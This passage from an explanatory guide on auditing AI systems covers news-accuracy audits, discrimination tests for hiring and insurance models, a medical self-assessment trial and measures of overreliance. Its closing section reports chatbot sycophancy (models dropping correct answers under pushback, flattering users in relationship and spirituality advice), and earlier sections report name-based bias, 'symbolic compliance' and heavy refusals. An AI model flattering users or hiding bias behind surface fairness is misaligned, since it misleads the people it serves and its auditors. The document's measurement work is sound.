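The overall figures for news, 51 and 45 per cent, are not comparable because most of the broadcasters and languages were new in the larger study. The BBC/EBU report therefore compares only the BBC's answers, 362 in the earlier study and 237 in the later one. The share with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent. If the answers were independent, the 95 per cent interval for this fall would run from about 6 to 22 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

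The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell from 31 to 25 per cent, but the interval runs from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of 13. An auditor would have needed about 875 answers in each study to detect a six-point fall reliably. These calculations somewhat understate the uncertainty and the number of answers needed, because all four assistants answered the same questions and a hard question tends to cause errors in several of them.

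Even a real fall in the error rate would not prove that the assistants had improved. The BBC used paid versions of three assistants in 2024 and free versions in 2025, which would normally make the 2025 results worse. But the questions may have become easier. In 2024 the BBC chose questions from people who wanted to understand a topic, not just retrieve a fact, while the 2025 set included "Who is the Pope?" The organisers also had to settle the 2025 questions further in advance, which left less room for breaking news. The BBC/EBU report presents the comparison only as indicating the general direction, and the data don't support more than that.

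The results also became dated quickly. By 16 October 2025, five days before publication, OpenAI had replaced the GPT-4o model behind free ChatGPT with a version of GPT-5. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 round seems to have appeared. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then 10 per cent of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news, up from about 7 per cent a year earlier.

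### Fixed or fresh questions

Reusing the same questions makes two audits comparable, but the questions can leak and go out of date. Questions about news may be outdated within weeks. The benefits agency's questions last longer, though somebody has to check the answer key against each new edition of the manual. Fresh questions avoid leaks and reflect what people currently ask, but they require a larger sample and may be easier or harder than the old ones.

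Fixed questions also support a narrower conclusion. NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the questions in a test, from *generalised accuracy*, which is accuracy on the wider set of questions that they stand for. The October news audit has 2,709 answers to only 30 core questions. The margin of error is about 2 points if one treats the answers as independent, but a different 30 questions could have given a noticeably different result. Asking the same 30 in more languages, or more times, would not remove that uncertainty. AI 800-3 uses statistical models that separate the difficulty of the questions from the variation between attempts, and NIST tried them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks.

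Keeping the questions secret reduces the risk of leaks. NIST's AITE evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, withholds its test data from developers (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). A small agency can avoid publishing its questions, but it still has to send them to the provider's servers for each test run, so it should check whether its contract allows the provider to train on them.

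A mixture of fixed and fresh questions makes sense for most deployers. The benefits agency could keep about 600 private questions to compare results with the last audit and add several hundred fresh ones from recent transcripts. If the score rises on the old questions but not on the new ones, the auditor should suspect a leak. Replacing some of the old questions at each audit with fresh ones that caseworkers have already marked would keep the fixed set reasonably close to what applicants now ask.

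## Testing for discrimination

An AI system can treat groups unequally in the decisions it makes or recommends, the quality of the help it gives, and the way it portrays people, and each of these requires a different test.

| Unequal treatment in | Example | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | A hiring tool recommends fewer women for interviews | Compare selection rates, then run a correspondence test |
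| Quality of service | A benefits chatbot makes more mistakes in Spanish | Ask the same questions in each language or dialect and compare accuracy |
| Portrayal | A chatbot makes the nurse a woman in every story | Collect many open-ended answers and compare their content |

Asking a model for its opinions doesn't replace these tests. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 refused to endorse the statement that women are bad at managing people, but still preferred men's names when choosing someone to lead a management workshop.

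Poor service to one group can also lead to unfair decisions about that group. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of speech recognition software, which consistently makes more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses this software for its transcripts, the errors enter the official record and may affect the judgment.

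### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest test of decisions is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a hiring tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. That is below the warning threshold of 0.8 in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC)'s "four-fifths rule", so the tool needs a closer look.

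With few applicants, the ratio is very uncertain. If the tool judged 100 men and 100 women, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.51 to 1.10. With 1,000 of each, it still runs from 0.66 to 0.85. The ratio can also be close to 1 when one group is refused much more often than the other. A system that approves 98 per cent of one group and 96 per cent of another has a ratio of 0.98, although it turns down the second group twice as often. The auditor should therefore publish both groups' rates along with the ratio.

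The result also depends on what counts as being selected. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5, using their résumés and interview transcripts. When only a 5 counted as selection, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. When a 4 was enough, it selected White applicants more often, and at a cut-off of 3 the groups were nearly equal. Most of these differences were too uncertain to support firm conclusions, but an auditor who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could make the model appear to favour either side or neither, so it is safest to use the employer's own cut-off.

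Even a precise impact ratio cannot show why the rates differ. One group of applicants may have more experience, or the tool may be biased.

### How a correspondence test works

A correspondence test separates these explanations by changing only the signal of group membership. Social scientists used it on human employers long before anyone used it on AI. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) recounts the best-known experiment, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applicants with names like Emily or Greg got 50 per cent more callbacks than applicants with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

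Gaebler and colleagues adapted the test to AI. An auditor can follow most of their steps:

1. Build matched cases. The researchers made eight versions of each real application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). They removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband.
2. Vary the signal. They changed names, titles and pronouns. The names came from North Carolina's voter records, and the researchers picked the 20 first-and-last-name pairs that most strongly suggested each group.
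3. Check that the model notices. They asked each model to state the applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time.
4. Repeat the calls for each case, as Facchini did in the audit of investment decisions.
5. Estimate the gap between the groups' average ratings or selection rates.
6. Calculate the uncertainty in a way that allows for answers that belong together, which is called clustering.
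7. Correct for the number of comparisons.
8. Run the test again with reworded instructions and different supporting documents.

Clustering makes a large difference. Suppose a model responds less favorably to the name Brittany. Asking about Brittany 150 times measures that bias precisely but provides little evidence of how the model treats women in general. Facchini found that results for the 36 names in the investment test differed by more than random variation in the answers could explain.

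With $m$ names in each of two groups and $r$ calls per name, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance error) is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\left(\sigma_{\text{name}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{call}}^2}{r}\right)},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{name}}$ is how much the names differ within a group and $\sigma_{\text{call}}$ is how much repeated answers about one name differ. Take 18 women's and 18 men's names with 150 calls each, and set $\sigma_{\text{call}}$ to 1 and $\sigma_{\text{name}}$ to 0.2. The standard error is 0.072. An auditor who ignored the differences between names would calculate 0.027, and a gap of 0.10 would look like overwhelming evidence when it could easily be chance. Doubling the calls per name lowers the standard error only to 0.069, while doubling the number of names lowers it to 0.051. More names are therefore a better use of the money than more repeats.

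The right variable to cluster by depends on the test's design. Gaebler and colleagues clustered by original application, because all eight versions of a strong application tend to score well. In Facchini's test, every name appeared with both kinds of university, so the effect of a particular name on a model's output largely cancelled out of the education gap, though it could not cancel out of the gaps for gender and origin.

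For multiple comparisons, Facchini used the Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's but gives the same protection against false alarms. The auditor sorts the $k$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/k$, the second with $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so all three gaps are significant, whereas only the first would be under Bonferroni.

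*EconEvals* (2025), which tests AI models on economic decisions, measured how patient the models' choices were when the user was given each of the 36 names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. It compared Black with white names and women's with men's names for every model, and one comparison was significant at the 5 per cent level. Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 13.0 per cent for women's names and 12.3 per cent for men's, where a higher figure means less patient choices. The paper notes that this fits an assumption that women are more impatient, but one small gap among so many comparisons could also be due to chance.

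### What the hiring audits found

Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated women moderately higher than otherwise identical men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates higher than White ones. In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompts, told the model to follow the EEOC's guidance, or changed the school district to a mostly White one in West Virginia.

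Audits from 2026 have also found that models favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese prompts, companies and résumé formats, and found that all five models preferred women, slightly more strongly in finance than in healthcare. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), David Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, swapped the gender labels on identical profiles. Most models chose women slightly more often for promotions, university places and loans, but treated men and women almost equally in decisions about layoffs and evictions.

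Rozado (2026) also points out that a gap in résumé screening appeared when models chose between two candidates and largely disappeared when they rated each résumé alone. An employer who ranks candidates against one another therefore learns little from an audit that scored them separately.

*Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) tested six models on 1,388 vehicle insurance claims. It varied the claimant's gender (male, female, non-binary or unspecified) and whether the prompt included the claimant's name and account of the accident. No model treated men and women significantly differently when it had all the information, but three did when some was missing. Nearly all the bias concerned non-binary claimants and those of unspecified gender, so an ordinary audit comparing only men and women would have missed it.

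Average scores can miss bias too. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out*, Botelho and Wang (2026) asked GPT models to evaluate identical start-up pitches under different founders' names, 26,000 times. The models did not systematically give founders from underrepresented groups lower scores. They were less likely to rank women and minority founders last, but no more likely to rank them first. If a fund backs only the top-ranked pitch, moving a founder from tenth to seventh improves her group's average rank but does not get her funded. Auditors should therefore compare groups on the outcome that matters to applicants, which here is the chance of ranking first.

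Botelho and Wang then showed GPT a pitch along with a simulated opinion from a biased human investor. GPT corrected the bias more readily when the opinion referred openly to the founder's identity than when it looked like neutral business criticism, but even then the corrections were limited. They interpret the overall pattern as "symbolic compliance", in which the models suppress obvious discrimination without changing how they judge. This interpretation gives auditors a good reason to include subtle cases.

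Telling a model to be fair does not reliably make it fair. In the Japanese audit, the preference for women persisted despite an instruction to disregard names and gender. Facchini cites a 2026 study by Tanlamai and colleagues in which an instruction to ignore discrimination-related content could widen a racial gap. The Japanese researchers also tried a privacy filter, but excluded GPT-4o from that comparison because it refused 42 per cent of the time. An employer that adds such a remedy should then repeat the test and count refusals by group.

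These results don't show that AI generally favours women or minorities. Gaebler and colleagues cite studies that found gaps in the opposite direction, and think the final stages of training may leave biases that are hard to predict. Second-hand accounts can also be unreliable. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* and *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) both summarise a 2024 study of 40 occupations by Nghiem and colleagues. The first reports a preference for White women's names and the second for White men's, so at least one summary is wrong.

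### Why COMPAS could be fair and unfair

A correspondence test checks whether a signal of group membership changes the decision. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was instead about how its predictions compared with what people went on to do. ProPublica objected to the tool's unequal false-positive rates, and Northpointe defended it as calibrated.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be right. A tool marks defendants as high or low risk. In both groups, 60 per cent of those marked high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those marked low risk, so the tool is calibrated.

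| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Marked high risk | 750 | 250 |
| High risk and reoffend | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Low risk and reoffend | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| False-positive rate | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False-negative rate | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Someone in group A who would never reoffend is about four times as likely to be marked high risk as a similar person in group B. The cause is the difference in reoffending, which puts many more people from group A in the high-risk category. In symbols, if $p$ is the share who reoffend, PPV the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates, then

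$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If positive predictive value is the same in two groups but the prevalence of the outcome differs, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups unless the predictions are perfect. Chouldechova published this result in 2017, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published a similar one for risk scores the same year.

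A better audit could not have settled the dispute, because someone has to choose which standard of fairness to apply. Equal false-positive rates mean that people who would not have reoffended are equally likely to be wrongly flagged, whatever their group. Calibration means that a score indicates the same likelihood of reoffending for every group, which matters to a judge who has to interpret it. An agency that used a language model to flag benefit applications for fraud checks would face the same choice. If it chooses after seeing the results, it can pick whichever standard the system happens to meet.

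Both standards also require knowing what happened to people afterwards. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job, which is one reason correspondence tests are so common in hiring.

### Worse answers for some users

In our invented audit, the benefits chatbot's accuracy was 8 points lower in Spanish than in English, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 13 points. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but people who asked in Spanish may have asked harder questions, such as those about immigrants' eligibility.

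To find out whether a gap in the chatbot's performance for Spanish speakers comes from the language or from the topics they ask about, the auditor can have bilingual caseworkers translate every question and ask the chatbot all of them in both languages. If the gap persists, the chatbot handles Spanish worse. If it disappears, the chatbot is weak on the topics that Spanish speakers ask about, and the agency should improve the manual or the instructions for those topics. The audit should still include the original, unmatched questions, since they show what service each group actually gets.

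The same method works for dialects and for people who write with difficulty, if people from those groups write the questions. Auditors can also put a short profile of the user before the question. In a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, cited by Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when the profile suggested weaker English or less education. Swapping names would not reveal this kind of problem, because it leaves the user's own words unchanged.

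### Swapping names in open-ended chat

A chatbot that helps with letters and stories has no selection rate to compare, so Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI changed the user's name and compared the answers. Their data included 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT subscribers, and they sorted common ones into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or a résumé. They generated answers to each prompt under different user names, using only the first message of each conversation because a different first answer could have changed the rest.

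GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. At first the researchers labelled each answer with its group, and GPT-4o classified nearly every difference as a stereotype, often even when they reversed the labels. They then removed the labels and had GPT-4o decide which answer a stereotype would assign to a woman and which to a man. It judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time.

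Chance differences can still look like stereotypes. Suppose a user asks for project ideas for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. If women and men both get education projects half the time, a quarter of random pairs will have education for the woman and engineering for the man. Another quarter will have the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the forward rate:

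$$\text{net rate} = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reverse stereotype}).$$

In this case the net rate is zero. If women got education projects 60 per cent of the time and men 50 per cent, the forward rate would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the reverse rate 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, giving a net rate of 10 per cent.

Across random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent for every model tested. This average includes many requests, such as sums, that leave little room for a stereotype. On story writing, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged above 2 per cent, while the newer models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. Earlier versions of four models, from before reinforcement learning, showed biases roughly 3 to 12 times as large, which suggests that this training reduced them.

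The results for race are less certain than those for gender. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90 per cent of the time for gender stereotypes, but less often for racial ones. The study found fewer racial than gender stereotypes, and some of that difference may arise because GPT-4o judged racial stereotypes less reliably. The study covered only English text, two genders and four racial groups.

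Swapping names can also reveal harmless differences. Users with women's names more often got stories with female protagonists, which some people would welcome. The researchers used GPT-4o to propose differences from samples of answers, merge duplicates and label a large set of chats. They then kept the differences that were statistically significant. Human raters did not always see the features GPT-4o identified, so an auditor should have people check its findings before publishing them.

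OpenAI has made the test part of its standard evaluations. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the test now uses more than 600 difficult prompts in conversations that begin with the user giving a name. GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as its two predecessors or slightly better. The GPT-5.6 system card, published in July 2026, still includes the test.

The current version is narrower than the original. It compares only men's and women's names, and it uses prompts that OpenAI chose because GPT-4o-mini had often given biased answers to them. Newer models may be biased on different prompts. OpenAI also divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use, reasoning that the prompts are about ten times as hard as ordinary ones. The published figure is therefore a rough estimate, more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often users will encounter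 a stereotype.

### What names can and cannot show

A name can suggest social class, age or religion as well as ethnicity. A model that favors Emily over Lakisha may be responding partly to the parental income it associates with each name. Auditors can reduce this problem by using many names per group, matching them by birth year and parents' education, and varying a separate signal of class, such as a hobby. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* uses popular names from the 1980s and the 2010s, which makes it easier to separate the effects of age and ethnicity. Facchini used only three names for each combination of gender and origin, generated them with ChatGPT, and acknowledges not having checked how people or software interpret them.

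This objection affects how we explain the harm more than the harm itself. Lakisha loses the interview whether the model reacted to her ethnicity or to her presumed class. But an employer needs to know which it was to fix the problem.

A good result is harder to interpret, because a system that deletes every name before rating applicants would pass a name-based test perfectly but could still recognise groups from other details. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teachers' applications, the impact ratios changed little, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately. An auditor should therefore check real selection rates even when a system passes a correspondence test.

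### From test prompts to real use

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* criticises name-based hiring studies for using strictly designed scenarios that may not carry over to other occupations or real applications. The evidence supports this concern. The gap Rozado found depended on whether the model compared candidates, and several of the gaps in insurance depended on what else was in the prompt. In the OpenAI study, replacing "5" with "some" in the request for project ideas removed the difference between the responses to the two names.

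However, the problem comes from relying on one artificial prompt, which auditors can avoid. Gaebler and colleagues used real applications, and Eloundou and colleagues used real requests. A deployer can also run the test inside its own product, with its own instructions, documents and cut-off. It should avoid the famous names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, since these may be in the model's training data and lead it to recognise the test. Even then, the test covers only the system's output. Finding out what recruiters do with that output requires a study of the recruiters ("Testing what people do with the system").

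### Who should test what

Raman and colleagues accept that a provider cannot test for discrimination in uses it does not know about, so they divide the work between providers and deployers. They want providers to study how development choices, such as the data used for further training, affect fairness later on. Providers should also disclose whom they supply, or at least enough information for outside researchers to study these effects. Deployers, who are closer to the users, should disclose information about those users and about how the system adapts to them. They should also evaluate the system's output, its effect on decisions in their organisation and its wider effects on society.

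For the benefits chatbot, the provider would publish what it knows about how well the model handles Spanish and how names affect its answers, while the agency would compare answers in the two languages and check whether Spanish speakers lose benefits more often. If 40 employers use the same model to screen applicants, a person it marks down may be rejected by all 40, but an audit of one employer would show only one rejection. Neither the provider nor a single customer could detect this problem alone, and knowing whom the provider supplies would help.

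Raman and colleagues do not require a particular outcome, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8, because the right standard depends on the context. This makes sense for a provider whose model has thousands of uses. It is less convincing for a deployer, which knows what its system is for and can decide before the test how large a gap it will accept. Raman and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure does not guarantee accountability. If the agency publishes the gap between English and Spanish but does not fix the chatbot, applicants who ask in Spanish will keep getting more wrong answers.

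## Testing what people do with the system

A chatbot can follow its manual perfectly and still mislead the person using it. Caseworkers who mark the benefits chatbot's answers against the manual would miss problems that depend on what applicants type and how they use the answers. Suppose an applicant asks whether she qualifies for food assistance but forgets to say that her son has moved back in. The chatbot gives the right answer for the household she described, but that answer may be wrong for her actual household. Another applicant may get the right answer and misread it, or not believe it. Someone who has found no mistakes for a month may stop checking.

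If software rejects job applications automatically, an auditor can find out what happens to applicants by testing the software's decisions alone. But when a person describes a problem to an AI system, reads its answer and decides what to do, the auditor has to test the person and the system together.

### A trial of medical self-assessment

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford ran the best-known test of this kind, with 1,298 participants in Britain. They released the results in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (LLMs are large language models, which power chatbots), and Nature Medicine published the paper in February 2026 under a different title.

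Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* describes one in which a 20-year-old student gets a crippling headache on a night out. The scenario includes an important clue, that it hurts him to look down, among less relevant details such as his regular drinking and recent exams. A team of physicians unanimously agreed that the right answer was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which needs emergency treatment.

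The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The table combines figures from VentureBeat and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

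| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | 47.0% | About 43% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | Not reported |

The models made no clear difference to people's choice of action, and people who used a model named a relevant condition less often than the control group. The control group was at least 36 per cent more likely to name one, based on these rates. VentureBeat reports 76 per cent, probably because it compared odds rather than probabilities.

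### Where the conversations failed

Some participants left out facts the model needed. One, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ wrongly suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) compares two participants who described the same brain haemorrhage. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told that person to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model told them to lie down in a dark room.

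*Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that in many chats a relevant condition came up, but the participant had dropped it by the end. GPT-4o suggested at least one relevant condition in 65.7 per cent of its conversations, while at most 34.5 per cent of participants' final answers contained one. So in at least 31 of every 100 cases, a relevant condition appeared in the chat but not in the final answer. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* says the models often mixed good and bad information, which people struggled to tell apart, so it would be unfair to blame users for all of these omissions.

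The researchers read only about 30 conversations in detail, which is enough to show that these failures happen but not to estimate how common each one is.

Neither of the usual substitutes for human participants predicted the results. The researchers compared each model's score on medical exam questions with the scores of people using it, and the exam score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some models scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while people using them scored below 20 per cent.

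The other substitute was a simulated patient, a second language model that played the participant. Its instructions were to use lay terms, keep its messages short, and avoid medical knowledge and invented symptoms. Simulated patients named a relevant condition almost twice as often as real people. One likely reason is that a language model can't fully set aside its medical knowledge, so it tends to mention the symptoms that matter and recognise the right condition when it appears.

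Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the models' score "alone", 94.9 per cent, was somewhat misleading because people with expertise had probably worded those queries. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the groups of participants, which is the stronger result because the researchers assigned people at random.

The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* points out another limitation, which is that participants acted out illnesses from a script. Real patients know their own bodies and can answer follow-up questions that a script doesn't cover. They may also be frightened or in pain and explain themselves less clearly, and the trial can't show which effect is larger.

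### What is known about newer models

All three models in the trial are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with current ones. The registry entry for a larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants, a comparison of AI with ordinary internet search, and completion in July 2025, but no results appear to be public. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* is a trial of an interface meant to fix the problems of missing symptoms and misread advice, and is still listed as recruiting.

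The closest evidence on newer models comes from a test without human participants. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues wrote four cases that open with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and reveal the danger later. In July 2026 they sent each case to three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, once with no instructions and once with a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

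| What the model did | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan, such as sleeping it off | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for the patient to read to a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

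Early advice can be safe, but a patient who reads about bland food and rest may close the chat before reaching the questions. In one case, a vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which emerged only in later messages. Without the instruction, none of the models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, and with it only one of three did. The instruction therefore changed the order of the conversation more reliably than it brought out the diabetes and the missed dose.

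These results suggest that newer models can still fail in the way the Oxford trial found, and that a deployer can fix part of the problem in the system prompt. They don't show how often real patients would come to harm. Hua and colleagues ran each case once per model and condition, and they used OpenAI's "chat-latest", a name that OpenAI can point at a different model at any time.

### Making simulated users more useful

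In a fixed script, the patient reveals the decisive facts whether or not the model asks for them. Hua and colleagues therefore repeated two of their cases with a simulated patient that answered only the questions it was asked, in replies of at most 80 tokens. This is a better test of whether a model asks the right questions, though it doesn't test whether a person would understand the model's answers.

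An auditor of the benefits chatbot could go further by making simulated applicants leave out the same information that real applicants do in transcripts. If a third of real applicants don't mention a household member in their first message, a third of the simulated ones shouldn't either. The auditor should then test real and simulated applicants on the same cases and compare the results. If simulated applicants reach the right conclusion 80 per cent of the time and real ones 50 per cent, the simulation is still useful for finding faults, but not for estimating how many applicants the chatbot helps.

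### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four combinations. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer when one could have noticed the error, and *underreliance* means rejecting a right one. To measure both, an auditor can plant errors in a controlled task:

1. Write cases that participants could solve with the policy manual beside them, and record the correct answers.
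2. Replace some of the chatbot's answers with wrong ones, modelled on mistakes it has really made.
3. Have each participant give a first answer alone, then read the advice and give a final answer.
4. Count how often participants accept right and wrong advice.
5. Tell participants afterwards which answers were wrong, so that nobody leaves with false information about benefits.

Suppose 50 applicants each get eight pieces of advice, of which six are right and two are wrong. (These figures are invented.)

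| | Advice was right (300) | Advice was wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 270 | 60 (overreliance) |
| Rejected | 30 (underreliance) | 40 |

The two rates are

$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice}} = \frac{60}{100} = 60\%,$$

$$\text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}} = \frac{30}{300} = 10\%.$$

The applicants responded correctly to 310 of the 400 pieces of advice. Accepting every piece would have been correct 300 times, so the applicants' own judgement added little.

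The real chatbot is right 93 per cent of the time. With the same habits, applicants would respond correctly in 0.93 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.40, or 86.5 per cent of cases, against 93 per cent for somebody who accepted every answer. Accepting every answer is not necessarily the best policy, though, because believing a wrong answer can harm an applicant far more than rejecting a right one. The auditor should therefore report how often applicants accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones, and weigh the two rates by the harm that each kind of mistake causes.

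Auditors can also use these rates to check whether a remedy works. Suppose the agency adds a warning to every answer, and applicants then accept 75 per cent of right answers and 45 per cent of wrong ones. Overreliance has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent, but underreliance has risen from 10 to 25 per cent. The gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 points, so the warning has made applicants more suspicious of all answers without helping them recognise errors.

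The first answer in step 3 matters because a participant who already had the right answer did not need to rely on the advice. The auditor should therefore also report the rates for cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But people may defend an answer they have already given, so a separate group that sees the advice from the start is a useful check.

The method's main weakness is that the test can make people unusually careful. In this example, a quarter of the advice is wrong, compared with 7 per cent in real use, and participants know they are in a study. The overreliance rate in real use could well be higher than 60 per cent. The 400 responses also come from only 50 people, so the auditor has to cluster them by person when calculating the uncertainty.

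### Measuring sycophancy

Sycophancy is hard to detect with single questions because it often appears only after the user has expressed an opinion. For questions with a known answer, an auditor can object to the chatbot's reply without offering new evidence, such as by writing "My neighbour says that's wrong." The auditor then counts how often the chatbot abandons a right answer. If the benefits chatbot abandons 27 of its 180 right answers, the rate is 15 per cent. The auditor should also object to its wrong answers, this time quoting the relevant rule, because a chatbot that never changed its answer would pass the first test but be useless to an applicant who had spotted a real mistake.

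A variant puts the pressure in the first message. Hua and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which some messages mentioned that family or friends had played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, these mentions significantly changed how urgently the system recommended care (odds ratio 11.7, 95 per cent interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care. The wide interval means the size of the effect is very uncertain.

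Personal advice can't be scored against an answer key, so researchers have to judge the conversation itself. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the largest published example. The company took a random sample of one million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept those from unique users, about 639,000. An AI classifier identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and sorted them into nine subjects.

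To protect privacy, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the conversations instead of having staff read them. The grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave only as much praise as an idea deserved, and spoke frankly. Claude failed, for example, if it agreed that a user's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side.

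| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| User pushed back | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

Spirituality had the highest rate of sycophancy, but relationships came up far more often, in 12 per cent of the guidance conversations. Roughly 1,100 of these 4,500 or so conversations were sycophantic, which is a third of all the sycophantic ones. People also pushed back in 21 per cent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 per cent on other subjects. An auditor who tested only polite, single questions would therefore miss much of the sycophancy.

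Anthropic used these patterns to write training examples for its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. To test the new models, it took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had each one continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent within a conversation. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that much else changed between the models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training examples.

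Anyone who copies this test should rerun the old model on the same conversations. If the auditor chose those conversations because the old model had failed in them, some of the failures were partly due to chance, so even an unchanged model would probably do better on a second attempt.

The percentages also depend on what the grader counts as sycophantic. Here one Claude model graded others, and people checked only a small number of its results, all from conversations that users had agreed to share. An outside auditor could have people of different faiths mark a sample of the spirituality conversations, since a reply that looks like flattery to one reader may look like ordinary respect to another. User ratings are a poor alternative, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update.

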